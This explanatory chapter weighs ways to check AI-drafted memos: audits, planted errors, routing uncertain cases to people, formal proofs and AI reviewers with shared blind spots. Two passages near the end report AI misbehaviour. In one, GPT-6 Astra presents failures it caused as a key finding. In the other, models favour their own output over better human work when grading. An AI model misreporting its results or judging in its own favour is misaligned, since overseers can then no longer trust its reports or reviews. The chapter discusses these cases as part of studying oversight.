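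## Sampling, selective automation and machine checks

A firm that wants careful work can review a few memos at random, send people only the drafts most likely to be wrong, or automate part of the checking, instead of paying for a review of every memo.

### Random audits

At a 2% error rate, the $30 check saves the analyst $8 of her own expected losses, so she gains $22 by skipping it. Her employer can cancel that gain by auditing some memos to find out whether she checked them. She then checks when

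audit rate × consequence of a skipped check ≥ gain from skipping.

If the firm audits 5% of memos, the penalty has to be at least $440, or about five hours of the analyst's pay. If the firm can't take more than $100 off her bonus, it has to audit at least 22%. Even that is cheap, because an audit that takes $30 of a colleague's time adds $6.60 per memo, while each check the analyst now makes costs $30 and prevents $80 of damage.

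The arithmetic works only if the audit reveals whether she checked. An auditor who just looks for faults in finished memos learns very little about that, because 98% of unchecked memos are sound. Checking lowers the share of faulty memos from 2% to 0.4%, so skipping the check makes an audited memo only 1.6 percentage points more likely to draw a penalty for faults. At a 5% audit rate, that penalty would have to be $27,500 to deter skipping, even if the auditor found every fault.

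The firm could instead ask her to copy the supporting passage next to each claim, so that an auditor can compare a few claims with their passages. If this adds five minutes to each check, the necessary consequence rises from $440 to $590. She could still skip the reading by having an AI collect the passages.

An audit also changes her behaviour only if she expects it. If she believes the audit rate is 1% when it is really 5%, a consequence of $440 is too small to change what she does. But if she knows that the firm audits every twentieth memo, she has a reason to check only those.

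Audits don't give the analyst more time to check. With the quota of 28 memos a day, she can check only seven, so at these rates the 21 unchecked memos would cost her an average of $462 a day, out of $630 in pay. She would probably leave or fake her records, as auditors do when they sign off on steps they haven't performed. A firm also has little reason to audit its staff if it bears only a tenth of the damage. The client would then need a contract that gives it the right to inspect the firm's checking.

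### Planted errors

A firm can also put known faults into some drafts and see whether the checker finds them. Airport X-ray software similarly adds an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then notifies the screener that the weapon was artificial.

A firm can plant faults in draft memos to find out whether an analyst is checking them, without recording how she does it. Suppose it plants a fault in 5% of drafts and penalizes her for each one she misses. She misses all of them if she doesn't check and 20% if she does. A penalty of $550 per missed fault is then enough to make her check. However, even if she checks every memo, she pays an average of $5.50 per memo for the planted faults she misses.

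The firm also learns her detection rate from the planted faults, which it can't do from real ones because it never hears about many of those she misses. It needs a fair number of planted faults to estimate the rate well. If she finds 40 out of 50, her true rate could be anywhere from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

More frequent faults may also make people better at finding real ones. In the tool searches by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, the miss rate was 30% when 1% of images contained a tool and 16% when 10% did. In *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012) told some participants that they had missed targets when they hadn't. These participants found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. False alarms would take up time at the analyst's firm too, because somebody has to look into each one.

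A more serious side effect is that a planted fault can reach the client. If 1,000 memos contain 10 real faults and the analyst misses faults at the rates from the tool searches, planting 90 more would cut the number of real faults she misses from 3 to 1.6. But she would also miss about 14 of the planted ones, which the firm would have to remove before the memos went out. If it forgot one in ten of those, clients would receive about as many new faults as the exercise had prevented.

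The planted faults must also resemble the AI's real errors. If the firm plants only wrong figures, the analyst learns to check figures, and her measured detection rate doesn't show how often she would notice an omitted competitor.

### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Audits and planted errors make people check more reliably, but they don't reduce the number of drafts to check. To reduce that number, the firm has to know which drafts need a person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studies this question with an online fact-checking experiment, and its August 2026 revision also estimates the effect of a newer AI.

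In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for every correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

The AI's estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements it gave an 80% chance of being true were true. Someone who follows the AI by answering "true" when its estimate is 80%, or "false" when it is 20%, is therefore right 80% of the time. People improve on the AI only if they do better than that. The table shows the accuracy that Agarwal and colleagues estimated for people shown each of three AI estimates.

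| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Correct if one follows the AI | Correct if a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved decisions when the AI put the probability that a statement was true between 33% and 69%, and made them worse outside that range. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. Less effort is a sensible response to a confident and calibrated AI, but in those cases people would have done even better to accept its answer immediately.

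Agarwal and colleagues attribute the mistake mostly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The loss of effort did less harm, too little to justify hiding the AI's estimate, which is sometimes the best choice in Dell'Acqua's model.

The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest along with its estimate. The table compares the predicted accuracy of different policies.

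| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 67.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 75.1% |

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues used a new group to test the four policies that involve people, plus a simplified version with three levels of AI confidence. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy. The results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Showing people the AI's estimates on uncertain cases made no detectable difference.

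Giving people only the uncertain cases, without the AI's estimates, improves accuracy slightly but saves a lot of time. The published averages imply that people would decide roughly a third of the statements under this policy. At the experiment's average of 47 seconds each, people need 13 hours to judge 1,000 statements. If they judge all of them with the AI's help, they get two more right than the AI would alone. If they judge only the uncertain third, they need a little over four hours, or somewhat more because uncertain cases take longer, and the total number of correct answers rises by 15.

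Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. In this case, human checking has nearly stopped being worthwhile, at least when it is done by members of the public who spend under a minute on a statement. A professional fact-checker might still add something. The database's labels are not perfect either. Agarwal and colleagues disagreed with three of the 50 they reviewed, and an AI or a person who is right about such a statement gets marked wrong.

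#### What happens if the confidence is wrong

The policy depends on the AI's confidence being calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o's raw scores by sorting them into 200 groups and calculating the share of true statements in each, using a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers. The analyst's firm has no such collection of memos, and it would need to repeat the calibration for each new model and type of work.

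Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI drafts are faulty, and the firm checks only the 250 about which the AI is least certain. Those 250 might contain 16 of the faults if the AI's confidence is informative, but only five on average if it is uninformative. A check still costs $30 and finds 80% of faults, each of which does $5,000 of damage.

| Drafts checked | Cost of checking | Damage prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
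| All 1,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| 250, with informative confidence | $7,500 | $64,000 | $56,500 |
| 250, with worthless confidence | $7,500 | $20,000 | $12,500 |

Good selection also strengthens the analyst's own incentive to check. In the second row, 6.4% of the drafts she checks are faulty, so each check reduces her own expected losses by $25.60. With a 5% audit rate, a consequence of $88 is now enough, instead of $440.

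The firm could easily miss the difference between the second row and the third, because nobody looks at the other 750 drafts. If it checked a random 100 of those and caught every fault in them, it would find no faults 56% of the time if confidence is informative and 11% of the time if confidence is worthless. A clean sample of that size is therefore only moderate evidence that the selection works.

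The choice of which drafts a person sees should also depend on how much damage a fault would do, not just on the AI's confidence. A $30 check is worthwhile above a 0.75% error rate if a fault does $5,000 of damage, and above 0.075% if it does $50,000. A draft the AI is 99.5% sure of can go out unchecked in the first case but not in the second.

### Tests and proofs

Machines can do some of the checking themselves, but a pass means something different for each kind of check.

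| Machine check | What a pass establishes | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gave the expected result on the inputs tried | Whether those inputs and expected results are the right ones |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the statement covers | Whether the property and the assumptions are the right ones |
| AI reviewer | Another AI system reported no fault | How often it misses faults, and which ones |

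An ordinary test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. Property-based testing instead tries many inputs and looks for one that breaks a general rule, such as that sorting a list never changes its length. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that works out such rules and tests them. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. People then had to validate the findings at length before reporting them, because a program that breaks a rule isn't faulty if the AI got the rule wrong.

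A formal proof covers every input. An expert or an AI writes down a property of the program and a mathematical argument that it holds, and a small program called a proof checker tests each step. Writing these proofs used to take a huge amount of work. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

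The cost has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Reading them nonstop at one line per second would take more than five years.

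Nobody has to read a proof that a machine can check. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI hallucinates while writing a proof, because the proof checker rejects invalid steps and the AI tries again. He would therefore rather have the AI prove its code correct than have a human review it. Proofs are the clearest exception to the assumption that human time sets a minimum cost for checking.

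The comparison with seL4 makes the fall in cost look larger than it is, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while most of Anthropic's proofs show only that a program won't fail in certain ways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, places where a test program calls a library, and apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on other processors. Still, OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

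#### Whether the property is the right one

Anthropic could reuse existing tests as the properties to prove, which worked well because almost everyone agrees that a library should not crash. Specifying a program's intended behavior is harder than specifying failures it must avoid, such as crashes.

The blog kirancodes.me quotes a theorem guaranteeing that if a compression program compresses a file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompresses it, the original comes back. Users want that guarantee, but a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem too. The theorem also doesn't cover decompressing files that the compressor didn't produce, such as damaged or malicious ones.

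Specifications can also be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026) examined the company Cryspen's code for ML-KEM, an encryption standard, and reports that Cryspen's formal specification had computed a different function from the published standard since August 2024. Completing every proof would therefore have shown that the code matched the wrong function. Nobody had completed the relevant proof, although a status document listed that part as verified. Symbolic Software is a critic of Cryspen, but the example is specific enough for others to check. Writing for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) agrees that developers should explain exactly what they verify, against which specification and under which assumptions, and says the company has begun revising its documentation to do so.

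AI makes the people who write specifications more important, but it doesn't necessarily give them more to read. Leip points out that the statements are much shorter than the proofs, and that the effort of examining a proof checker is spread over every program it is used on. A careful reader has to look for limits like those in his own result, which covers a Linux program from start to finish but allows it to crash during start-up and assumes a particular processor.

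Better tools can help with this reading. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using AI to verify the mathematics in one of the company's papers. The verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper. The team found no shortcuts in the AI's work, but a mistake in the part people had to take on trust weakened one of the theorems. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool for reviewing the statements.

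No proof checker can establish that the analyst's memo describes the client's market fairly, because nobody can write that as a formal property. A program could check that each quotation and figure appears in its source. This would catch the invented source and the 14% that should have been 4%, but not the worldwide sales figure that the memo presents as national, since that number is in the source.

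### AI reviewers and shared errors

An AI reviewer can read the memo for meaning, so it can in principle catch the mislabelled sales figure, but it may also miss the error. A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one misses.

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of faults. If a second one also misses 20%, and the two are independent, both miss 20% × 20% = 4%. But now suppose 10% of all faults are of a kind that neither can see, perhaps because both learned from the same misleading articles. To miss 20% overall, each has to miss a ninth of the remaining 90%. The share that both miss is then

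10% + 90% × 1/9 × 1/9 = 11.1%.

More generally, if each reviewer misses a share m of faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share m² + ρ × m × (1 − m). In this example ρ is about 0.44. The table adds a third reviewer, either another AI with the same blind spot or a person who also misses 20% of faults but shares no blind spot with the AIs.

| Reviewers | Faults missed if independent | Faults missed with a shared blind spot |
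|---|---|---|
| One AI | 20% | 20% |
| Two AIs | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three AIs | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Two AIs and a person | 0.8% | 2.2% |

However many AIs of this kind the firm adds, together they always miss at least 10% of the faults. After two of them, a third adds almost nothing, while the person removes four-fifths of the remaining faults, even though her detection rate is the same 80% as each AI's.

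The size of the shared blind spot is an assumption, and it will vary with the models and the work. A firm could measure it by planting faults in drafts and counting how many both reviewers miss. It would learn less about faults its staff wouldn't think to plant.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems are poor judges of their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If a firm asks such a model to choose between its own draft and a person's corrected version, the model may choose the uncorrected draft. Epoch's staff graded the tasks by their own standards, so part of the gap between the models' work and human work could reflect house style. But Tech Times' *When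 AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more biased.

An AI reviewer could easily miss a fault like one from an earlier round of Epoch's tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read only the write-up would have found the result clear and plausible, so a person or an AI had to check the set-up to catch the fault.

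AI reviewers are more useful when they point to a specific fault that somebody can confirm. In an early update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported on 1,752 suspected vulnerabilities that its model had rated high or critical. Specialists, mostly from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. A person who checks such a list spends most of her time on real faults, while the analyst who reads AI drafts at random finds a fault in at most one of every 50.

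### How far machines can replace human checks

These reviewers can make it efficient for humans to check much less. Suppose an AI reviewer costs a few cents per memo, catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound memos. At a 2% error rate, it flags 6.5% of all memos. The analyst checks those and confirms every real fault among them. The table leaves out the AI reviewer's cost.

| | Human time per memo | Damage per memo | Total |
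|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Analyst checks every memo | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| AI reviews, analyst checks flagged memos | $2 | $20 | $22 |
| AI reviews, analyst checks every memo | $30 | $4 | $34 |

The third option is the best, and it uses a fifteenth as much human time as the second. Checking the unflagged memos as well would cost $30 per memo and prevent about $17 of damage, so an employer who insisted on it out of habit would be wasting money.

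The analyst would also check the flagged memos without an audit. About a quarter of them are faulty, so each check saves her around $123 of her own losses. The AI reviewer is cheap enough that even a firm bearing only a tenth of the damage would pay for it.

With these figures, checking the unflagged memos becomes worthwhile once the average fault costs everyone more than about $8,800. The result also depends on the AI reviewer catching 80% of faults. If it shares many blind spots with the AI that wrote the draft and catches only half, 1.1% of unflagged memos are faulty, which is above the 0.75% at which a human check pays for itself. The reviewer has to catch at least about 65% of faults before the analyst can safely stop reading the unflagged memos, and a firm that has never measured this rate on its own memos doesn't know whether its reviewer does.

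AI is already reliable enough to partly automate some tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from Epoch's tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Work that used to need specialists is also getting cheaper. A software team writing on category.xyz spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The team now thinks AI agents could do more than 95% of that proof.

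Open-ended work is further from that point. On the research tasks in Epoch's November tests, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and have trouble identifying the key findings. An AI reviewer with the same habits is unlikely to flag a memo that answers a slightly different question from the one the client asked. The analyst can notice the mismatch if she has spoken to the client, but she won't see the memo if the firm gives her only the flagged ones.
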